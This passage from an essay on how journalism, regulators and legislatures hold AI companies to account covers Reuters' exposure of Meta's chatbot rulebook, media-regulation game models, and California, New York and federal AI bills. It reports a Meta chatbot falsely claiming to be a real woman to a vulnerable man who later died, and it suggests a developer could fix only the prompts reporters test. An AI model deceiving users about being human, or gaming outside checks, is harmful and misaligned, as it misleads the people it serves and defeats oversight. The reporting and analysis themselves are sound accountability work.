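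Outrage was most useful for getting regulators to start work. Ofcom opened its case after widespread reports about Grok, then found the fault in the age checks through its own inquiries, which the public had not asked for. Commitments can remain after a public campaign, as X's separate promises about terrorist content and illegal hate speech show. The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* quotes the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who credited those promises to sustained campaigning after an attack on a synagogue. X now sends Ofcom quarterly performance figures, and the first set showed that it had met its targets for reviewing reports quickly. Ofcom can keep checking these figures even if nobody else reads them, but they don't cover sexualised images.

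The more serious objection is that people react to vivid harms and miss hidden ones. Grok's images, like the contract behind the ChatGPT boycott, were public, and it took no expertise to see what was wrong with them. The response did reach beyond Grok's maker. The EU ban also applies to obscure websites, and in September Ofcom warned technology firms in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. But the ban and the warning both address the same kind of harm that caused the outcry.

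The European bill treated less visible harms differently. In the same position that called for the ban, Parliament proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and border control, until December 2027. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, described the final law in European Parliament's *AI Act* as extending certain timelines while securing the ban. The delay may have had good reasons, such as giving companies time to prepare. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system will rarely find out why, and has no picture to show a journalist.

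## Reuters on Meta's chatbots: investigative journalism as a monitor

On 14 August 2025, the news agency Reuters published two stories by its technology reporter Jeff Horwitz about the chatbots that Meta builds into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The stories drew on Meta's confidential rulebook, which allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Users could not have read these rules themselves, however hard they tried.

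### What the rulebook allowed

The stories helped Horwitz and a colleague win a 2026 prize for beat reporting, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. The rulebook was more than 200 pages long. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. Staff and contractors who trained the chatbots used it to decide which answers were acceptable, even if not ideal.

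| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Meta's response to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Removed the permission |
| Health | False information, such as crystals as a treatment for advanced cancer | Definitive advice, with words like "I recommend" | Left the permission for false information in place |
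| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent | Hate speech in general | No comment |
| Public figures | A false story about a royal's health, with a disclaimer | A nude image of a celebrity | No comment |

The second story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died in March 2025. The rulebook did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. His family gave Reuters the transcripts to warn others. Meta declined to comment on his death.

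Horwitz has not said publicly how he obtained the rulebook. When Hendrix (2025) asked him where it came from in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz explained only what it was for. The programmer Simon Willison called it a leaked copy, but Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that it was authentic.

Stone said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted Meta's actual policies, which ban sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Horwitz replied in the interview that the document was operational and that Meta was using it to train its model.

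The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, which anyone with an account could have tested. But a company can dismiss a bad conversation as a malfunction much more easily than it can dismiss a written rule that its lawyers approved.

Meta removed the rule that let its chatbots engage in romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about it and before the stories appeared. It kept the rules that let chatbots flirt with adults. It declined to give Reuters the revised document, so the public has to rely on Meta's account of what the new version contains.

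### What followed in the Senate, at the FTC and in the states

The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta and demanded drafts of the rulebook. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward J. Markey's office complained that the company had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. According to Reuters, Meta revised them slightly earlier, after Reuters sent it questions, so the prospect of publicity was enough to prompt the change. Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about chatbots in September 2023, almost two years before the report, but the rulebook became public only after a journalist obtained it.

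Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies on 25 August. They cited the revelations about Meta and warned that they would hold companies responsible for harming children. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began a study rather than a prosecution, ordering seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

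The industry faced pressure from more than the Reuters stories. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that both companies added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots after criticism, and mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. The removal of Meta's rule is easy to trace to Reuters, but the later measures have several plausible causes.

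The connection is weaker still for the largest legal action so far, in which eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of them also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children, and that states should make policies for the whole industry instead of one company.

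Coverage of these suits traces them to the states' earlier litigation over social media, not to the Meta rulebook. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens (2026)* notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the action against Meta in 2023. Axios reported in October 2026 that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. This demand also has no apparent connection to the Reuters reporting.

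The social media litigation suggests how long a leak can take to have its full effect. Horwitz broke the story of the Facebook Papers, another set of internal documents, in 2021. Two years later, states sued Meta over harm to teenagers. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that the company settled with 48 of them in August 2026, a week into a trial. It will pay up to $18 billion over ten years, or about 1.1% of its 2024 revenue each year, and add default time limits for young users. The order of events does not prove that the leak caused the settlement. But while most readers moved on, as the issue-attention cycle would lead us to expect, state lawyers were paid to work on the case and continued for years.

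### The economics of an investigation

In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James T. Hamilton estimated the value of investigative journalism. In one case, the News & Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, spent about $216,500 on a series about failures in the state's probation system, and the state reformed the system. Hamilton put the net benefit in the first year at $62.1 million, mostly from preventing murders by people on probation, or $287 for every dollar the newspaper spent.

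This series succeeded, but many investigations find nothing or change nothing. Even if only one in 20 did as well and the rest were worthless, the average return would still be about $14 per dollar. The estimate also assumes that the series led to the reform and that the reform led to the fall in murders, and neither is certain.

The newspaper received hardly any of the benefit. The $62.1 million comes to about $7 for each of the state's roughly 9 million residents, who benefited whether or not they bought the paper. To recover its costs from subscriptions at $100 a year, the paper would have needed the series to bring in more than 2,100 new subscribers. Diamond's monitor would face the same problem if it could not charge the investors.

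Rivals make the problem worse because they can repeat the facts in a story, since copyright protects only its wording. Hendrix interviewed Horwitz on a podcast the day the Meta stories appeared, and anyone could learn the main findings there. Reuters is better placed than most newsrooms because it sells its stories to other outlets. Still, Horwitz had covered Meta for six years and had begun his work on chatbots and children at his previous employer, which paid for part of the research but did not get the August stories.

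Reputation makes up some of the difference. The Pulitzer Prize came with $15,000, which would have covered about 7% of the North Carolina investigation, but the prestige is worth more than the money to a news agency and to a reporter's career. It gives agencies and reporters a private reason to provide a public benefit, much as Olson thought groups need to offer their members something for joining.

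In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy studied what happened to local governments' borrowing costs when local newspapers in the United States closed between 1996 and 2015. They compared the interest on local government bonds in counties that lost a newspaper with the interest in neighbouring counties that did not. After a closure, borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. On a $65 million bond, an extra 0.1 points costs $650,000 over ten years.

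A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so Gao, Lee and Murphy used neighbouring counties for comparison. They also found a similar effect when they looked at the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers for reasons unrelated to how well the local government was run. Government wages and deficits also rose after closures.

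Bond investors have a lot of money at stake and can hire analysts, yet they seem to have relied on local reporters. So concentrated monitors may not replace journalism as easily as the theory suggests. But the study is about local governments, which publish budgets and hold open meetings. Reporters have much less to start from when they investigate an AI company's safety decisions.

### Can news coverage replace regulation?

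Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers use evolutionary game theory to study whether the media could make AI developers behave safely. In such models, people copy whoever is doing better rather than calculating the best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models only developers and users. A developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product and pays an extra 0.2 to make the product safe. A user can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow a news outlet's recommendation. Some outlets investigate, are right 90% of the time and cost the user 0.05, while others are free and right half the time.

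| User's strategy | Payoff from a safe developer | Payoff from an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Follow the careful outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Follow the careless outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Safety pays for the developer only if

R × (2q − 1) × b > c

where R is the share of users who follow the careful outlet, q is the outlet's accuracy, b is what the developer earns from an adoption and c is the extra cost of safety. The term 2q − 1 appears because these users adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Users who always adopt, or who follow a coin toss, drop out of the condition because they treat safe and unsafe developers alike.

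With these numbers, a developer benefits from safety only if more than 62.5% of users follow the careful outlet. If the outlet's accuracy fell to 75%, every user would have to follow it for the developer just to break even on safety. At the original accuracy, halving the cost of safety would lower the required share to about 31%.

Following the careful outlet is users' best strategy only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better to avoid AI altogether. If more are, unsafe products are so rare that checking isn't worth it, and users who adopt everything free-ride on the readers whose scrutiny discourages developers from cutting corners. Developers then start cutting corners, the careful outlet becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats.

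Sometimes the system collapses instead, so that no developer is safe and no user adopts anything. Safe development kept recurring in cycles when half the developers were safe at the start, but died out when only 45% were. When safety cost less and the outlet cost more, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to collapse. Simulated populations could escape collapse if they occasionally tried new strategies at random. But cooperation broke down if careful news cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

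The second paper, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, adds regulators and treats news outlets as self-interested. An outlet that investigates is always right. One that doesn't is sometimes wrong and then loses reputation. Investigating pays if

F × w × (G + L) > K

where F is the share of users who follow the outlet's recommendations, w is the chance of being wrong without investigating, G is the reputational gain from a correct recommendation, L is the loss from a wrong one and K is the cost of investigating. If w is 50% and G and L are both 1, an investigation costing 0.5 pays once more than half of users follow the outlet. An investigation costing 5 would not pay even if everybody did. When the reputational stakes were too low, factual reporting collapsed in the model and unsafe development increased.

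If outlets reliably investigated developers, the developers behaved safely without regulation, and regulators stopped doing their job. If outlets investigated regulators instead, both regulators and developers did their jobs under a wide range of conditions, though not when regulation was very expensive. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The simulated outlets again investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, but this is weak evidence about how editors behave.

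The models' conditions are more useful than their conclusion that media can act as a regulator. In the first model, readers pay for news that helps them choose a product, so each investigation has a private benefit. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out harm to anyone except the user. A childless adult who read about Meta's rulebook learned nothing that would improve their own use of a chatbot. In the second model, outlets suffer when they are wrong. But if safety is a credence quality, nobody may ever discover that an outlet wrongly called a product safe. That would make L close to zero and careless reporting more profitable.

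Neither model accounts for a news report setting off a government investigation, as happened after the Reuters stories. Meta also faced little risk of losing users one by one, because its chatbots appear in the same inbox as messages from friends. Reporting probably influenced Meta more through senators and attorneys general than through customers, so in this case journalism complemented regulation rather than replacing it.

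### Who pays for reporting on AI

Subscribers are the least awkward source of money, but they pay mostly for news they can use. Investors and people in the industry will pay a lot to learn about a developer's next model. They have less reason to pay for an investigation of how chatbots treat other people's children. A publication that depends on these subscribers also depends on sources inside the companies it covers.

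Philanthropists can pay for stories that benefit people who never subscribe. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, places reporters in newsrooms and makes grants for coverage of AI. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Critics see a risk that such donors will tilt coverage towards the dangers they already worry about. Tarbell replies that its funders have no say over stories and that newsrooms keep editorial control. This is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate articles, but it is less convincing on the choice of subject, because a newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI risk will publish more about it.

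The same question arises for research on the media. The Future of Life Institute also paid for the workshop that produced Balabanova and colleagues' paper, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge a small grant from the institute. Readers can check the algebra, but the choice of assumptions deserves a careful look.

AI companies now pay publishers to use their articles. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, made a deal with OpenAI that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. That would pay for more than 1,000 investigations on the scale of the North Carolina series, though News Corp need not spend it that way. An editor might hesitate to upset such a large customer.

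Publishers reply that their commercial staff don't influence their reporters, and the Meta investigation supports them. In October 2024 Meta agreed to pay Reuters so that Meta's chatbot could use its news in answers, and ten months later Reuters still published the rulebook stories. But we can't know from one investigation how many other stories editors have dropped. Some publishers have the opposite conflict. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since 2023, so it could gain from coverage that makes the company look bad. The Times, too, says its newsroom is independent of its legal case.

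A mixture of funders is probably safer than a single one, because a donor worried about catastrophe and a publisher paid by OpenAI are unlikely to ignore the same story.

### What reporters cannot see

Journalists learn about an AI company from its products, its insiders, and victims who have evidence to share, as Wongbandue's family did.

Users can easily complain to the company itself, but outsiders can't see what happens to their complaints. Reuters' reporting on scams, which the Pulitzer Prizes also honoured, used internal documents to show how Meta handled such complaints. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The public learned this only because somebody shared the documents.

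Companies can also change the evidence that outsiders rely on. Japanese regulators were looking for scams by searching Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the documents, Meta staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. One aim was to make scams "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta removed these advertisements from its platforms altogether, so users benefited as well. That is true of the advertisements it deleted, but the searches then gave a misleading picture of how many scams were left. An AI developer could do something similar by fixing only the responses to prompts that reporters are known to test.

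That leaves insiders, and the chance that one of them talks depends on how many know. Suppose each employee who knows about a problem has a 2% chance of telling a journalist in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 98%. If ten know, it is 18%. Meta's rulebook went to staff and outside contractors, so it was the kind of document that leaks. A handful of engineers who decide to shorten a safety test are much more likely to keep it to themselves.

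Developers can lower that 2%. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the news site Vox that uncovered contract clauses barring departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story. Whistleblower protection would make it safer for insiders to talk, and disclosure laws would make reporters less dependent on insiders taking that risk.

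Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept its rulebook confidential, but called such documents some of the best evidence of how a chatbot will behave and wanted AI companies to be more open about them. If Meta had been obliged to publish its rules, any parent, rival or reporter could have spotted the passage about children in an afternoon. But a company that never runs a safety test has no results to publish or leak. To discover that a test is missing, someone has to know which tests the company should have run and have the authority to ask for them.

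## California, New York and Congress: diffuse public against concentrated industry

Unlike a reporter, a legislature can order an AI company to run a safety test and publish the result. But a bill requiring this sets the public's diffuse interest against the concentrated interest of the companies it would regulate.

### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a bill would cost five AI developers $20 million a year each and benefit each of California's 39 million residents by $10 a year. Residents would gain $390 million a year in total and developers would lose $100 million. A developer would pay up to $20 million a year to block the bill if it could do so alone, while a resident who could save it alone would give up at most $10 a year, or 20 minutes of time valued at $30 an hour, and no resident has that power.

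By Olson's reasoning, the developers should win. In 1971 the economist George Stigler went further and argued that industries actively acquire regulation, for example to keep out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he drew on Downs and Olson. They think some of his language exaggerated the power of business, which soon faced new environmental and consumer rules it had opposed.

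Stigler's article is the usual starting point for discussions of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A missing or weak law can therefore count as capture, as can a law that shuts out small rivals. Lobbying alone is not capture, since it may fail or even improve a bill.

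The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one theory could explain all regulation. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) describes the four kinds of politics that Wilson distinguished by whom a policy burdens and whom it benefits. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Everyone | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety rules for the largest developers |
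| Everyone | A few | Client politics | A ban on state AI laws |
| A few | A few others | Interest-group politics | Making developers pay publishers for training data |
| Everyone | Everyone | Majoritarian politics | Tax-funded lessons about AI in schools |

Safety rules belong in the first row, where the companies are expected to win unless a policy entrepreneur intervenes. A policy entrepreneur is a politician or campaigner who puts time and reputation into making the public care. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* gives the example of Ralph Nader, who labelled legislators' votes as for or against consumers. After he had roused voters a few times, the threat of doing it again was often enough to sway legislators, so voters didn't have to follow Congress themselves.

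The method depends on publicity. Melnick quotes an environmental lobbyist who said that his side won when the media paid attention and lost when an issue was highly technical or settled in private. If AI legislation is similar, the public's side should do better in the final vote on a bill than in the amendments before it.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* points out that Wilson's scheme has a weakness, because politics itself determines who bears a law's burdens. Legislators can choose how many companies an AI law covers, and so how many are likely to oppose it.

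### SB 1047: through the legislature but not past the governor

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill required developers to test whether their most powerful models could help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. It also protected whistleblowers and exposed companies to legal liability. Its AI restrictions applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power.

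The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes letters that Meta and Google wrote against the bill, and another from the startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders. Most startups would have been exempt, but many build on models that bigger developers release for free, and they feared that Meta and others would stop releasing them. The expected burden was therefore spread across more companies than the bill covered.

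Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also supported it. According to Fortune (2024), the head of Y Combinator mocked the bill's supporters as a network of effective altruists, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and often prioritises the risk that AI ends humanity. The complaint about funding is accurate, but the theory of free-riding suggests that someone like Tallinn had to fund them. Melnick notes that some of the best-known American environmental groups also started on grants from rich foundations.

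The legislature made some concessions. Pluribus News reported that amendments removed criminal penalties for perjury, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety, and dropped a proposed state body called the Frontier Model Division, which was one of several changes Anthropic had made a condition of its support. The whistleblower protections remained in the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in their long letters, perhaps because they did not want to be seen arguing for silencing employees.

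The state Senate had approved the bill 32–1 in May, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15. The policy entrepreneur had won easily in both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest developers, so this objection is unlikely to have been decisive.

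Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from the campaign for it, blames technology investors close to Newsom, such as Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This evidence is circumstantial, and Newsom may simply have thought the bill would harm an industry that is very important to California. Either way, the governor's veto power made the opponents' task much easier, because they had to persuade one person instead of a majority of 120 legislators. Voters favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll, but Newsom ran little risk with them because they had many other reasons to like or dislike him.

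### What SB 53 lost on the way

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped liability for catastrophes and relied on transparency. Its sponsors again included Encode and Economic Security California Action. The California State Assembly's analysis and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* show that the bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature.

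| Provision | Before amendment | After amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a company a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

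For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. The loss of audits probably matters more. Large developers must publish and follow safety policies, but without an auditor the state depends mainly on employees to reveal violations. An outside contractor who tests a model would be well placed to notice them, but the amendments removed protection for contractors.

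This fits the prediction that industry does better on details than on final votes. Few voters would hear that a clause about audits in 2030 had been cut. It is harder to say who was responsible for each cut. Gizmodo attributes one change, a reduction in the detail companies must disclose, partly to the technology industry. Wiener may have accepted others to avoid a second veto. The higher revenue threshold also spared smaller companies, which had been among the loudest opponents of SB 1047.

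A broader bill can attract far more opponents. In 2024 California legislators considered another bill, on discrimination by automated systems, that would have imposed costs on businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield, the dating company Bumble and Pfizer. The bill failed. A safety bill limited to a few developers therefore has a political advantage, even though those developers are rich.

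Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta called the new law a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased, while trade groups whose members include some of the big developers had urged Newsom to veto it. Industry Insider, however, lists Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. In August 2025, OpenAI had tried to soften California's approach by asking Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Because a company can also oppose a bill through its trade association, a friendly statement after the signing is weak evidence of what the company did beforehand.

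### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with Assemblymember Alex Bores as its best-known sponsor. While the act awaited the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) noted that similar laws in two major states might better withstand a federal attempt to override them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same cut California had made.

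New York did keep one stricter rule. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An industry-funded super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had meanwhile targeted Bores.

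Illinois adopted the provision that California had dropped. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have. A provision that fails in one state can therefore still pass in another, and people elsewhere may benefit too. Developers generally sell the same models nationwide, so a fault found in an Illinois audit would usually affect Californians as well. This gives every state some reason to leave auditing to another, but a single state's audit requirement may be enough to cover them all.

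It is a weaker kind of victory if Congress can override all of these laws at once.

### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a provision to a budget bill that would have used federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz was its main champion, and large technology companies and investors lobbied for it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The industry should have won easily under Wilson's scheme, because this was client politics, with benefits for a few developers and burdens spread over the whole public.

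Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the final push against the ban. She wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. These officials were defending their own powers and musicians were defending their income, so the fight became one between organised interest groups, rather than just between the industry and a diffuse public.

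The lopsided count also overstates senators' opposition to the idea. Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban with more exceptions, but then withdrew her support. Once the provision was certain to fail, Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Publicity probably helped, because a ban on all state AI laws is much easier to explain than an amendment about audits. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for areas where organised business dominates because few people are paying attention. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, he compares the scandals that disrupt quiet politics to earthquakes. The ban came to the Senate after years of social media scandals, which gave legislators of both parties a reason to distrust technology companies' promises.

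But the industry could try again, and the states' defenders had to defeat every attempt at a ban, since one success would be enough. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to try to stop states from regulating AI.

### What a count of lobbyists can show

For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

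| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 13,699 |
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client on AI issues | 1,672 | 6,110 |

By 2025 more than a quarter of federal lobbyists had worked on AI issues. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients made up the rest.

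This supports the claim that concentrated interests organise more readily. But the 3,570 people did not all work on AI full-time, as a single mention of it in a year was enough to be counted. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238 in three years, while the whole profession grew by only 1,036, so much of the increase must have come from lobbyists who added AI to their existing subjects, or from people who replaced them and took up AI.

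Corporate clients also wanted different things. The 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists included Microsoft, Meta and Google, but also Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. A hospital group might lobby for stricter duties on AI developers so that its members aren't blamed for a faulty product. The count may also be too low, because a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" on the form may be working on data centres.

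Spending figures have similar problems. Route Fifty (2026) reports that Google spent more than $3.5 million on technology-related lobbying in California in 2025, roughly five minutes' worth of its parent company's revenue of about $403 billion that year. This shows how little it costs a large company to take part, but not what the money bought. Google's lobbying payments in California hit a record in the third quarter of 2024, just as SB 1047 reached the governor. CalMatters (2024) found that Google had been funding groups that advertised against two bills to make technology companies pay for journalism, but someone who knew only the total might have linked it to the veto of SB 1047.

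Even perfect figures couldn't measure influence, because companies lobby hardest when they fear losing. The number of AI lobbyists was the highest on record in 2025, the year of both the 99–1 defeat and SB 53. A donor's private call to a governor may never appear in the data, and a bill that a legislator decides not to introduce won't either.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied methods of influence instead of people. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and hiring former officials to exaggerating what technology can do. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles, agreed on which mechanisms it described, and found 249 instances in total. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around existing laws, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

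Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their results also depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles team members had collected, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing them, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but under Wei and colleagues' definition, a tactic becomes capture only when it leads to a policy that is bad for the public.

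In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with American and European policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees thought that industry had a lot of influence over American AI policy but had not yet captured it. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or never be adopted.

### Safety advocates and rival companies

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fears the opposite. It relies on the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In its view, sincere safety advocates persuade lawmakers to see AI mainly as a danger, and large developers then use the resulting rules to burden smaller rivals. R Street isn't a neutral observer, as *SB 1047 Pushes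 Tech Innovation out of CA*, a case against the bill by the trade group Chamber of Progress, names it alongside the California Chamber of Commerce.

The state laws offer little support for the claim about smaller rivals. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047. If large developers had wanted SB 53 to burden startups, they would have wanted a low revenue threshold, but legislators raised it fivefold. A subtler version of the claim is more plausible. Melnick observes that companies that have already paid to meet a standard benefit when the law imposes it on competitors that haven't. SB 53 mostly requires what careful developers were already publishing, so it costs them little and may cost a careless rival more. That advantage isn't necessarily bad for the public, since it rewards the behaviour the law is meant to encourage.

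R Street has a better point about the advocates. The groups that campaigned for these bills chose to concentrate on catastrophes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed SB 1047, told Transformer that he doubted ordinary Americans would trust AI companies more because of disclosures about biological risks. Many people worry more about jobs and what chatbots say to teenagers. Policy entrepreneurs who act for the public can have different priorities from it, much as Diamond's monitor can have different interests from the investors. The people they claim to protect cannot withdraw funding when dissatisfied, as donors can.

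The companies also disagreed with each other, which makes it even harder to describe these fights as industry against the public. Elon Musk's xAI supported SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic supported both California bills after legislators changed them. When legislators hear that a safety rule would ruin the industry, they can point to a leading developer willing to accept it.

But a company that supports regulation also gets a chance to write it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing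 a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic had backed SB 53 a year earlier.

Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Somebody had given the draft to a reporter, and a few specialists knew the rival bill well enough to see what was missing, but the public had no part in this.

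## The 2026 US midterms: what voters said, ranked and did

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. Most people had told pollsters they were uneasy about AI, but hardly anyone named it as the issue that would decide their vote. On the same day, voters in dozens of communities turned against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems.

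### Why the polls ranged from under 1% to 64%

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so a majority of adults almost certainly thought AI was developing too quickly.

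Far fewer people named AI when pollsters asked for their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two such polls from October, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports another that the Republican firm Cygnal ran after the election. An NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, seems to contradict all three. The same figure appears in the title of EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026).

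| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | The pace of AI development | 64% said too quick |
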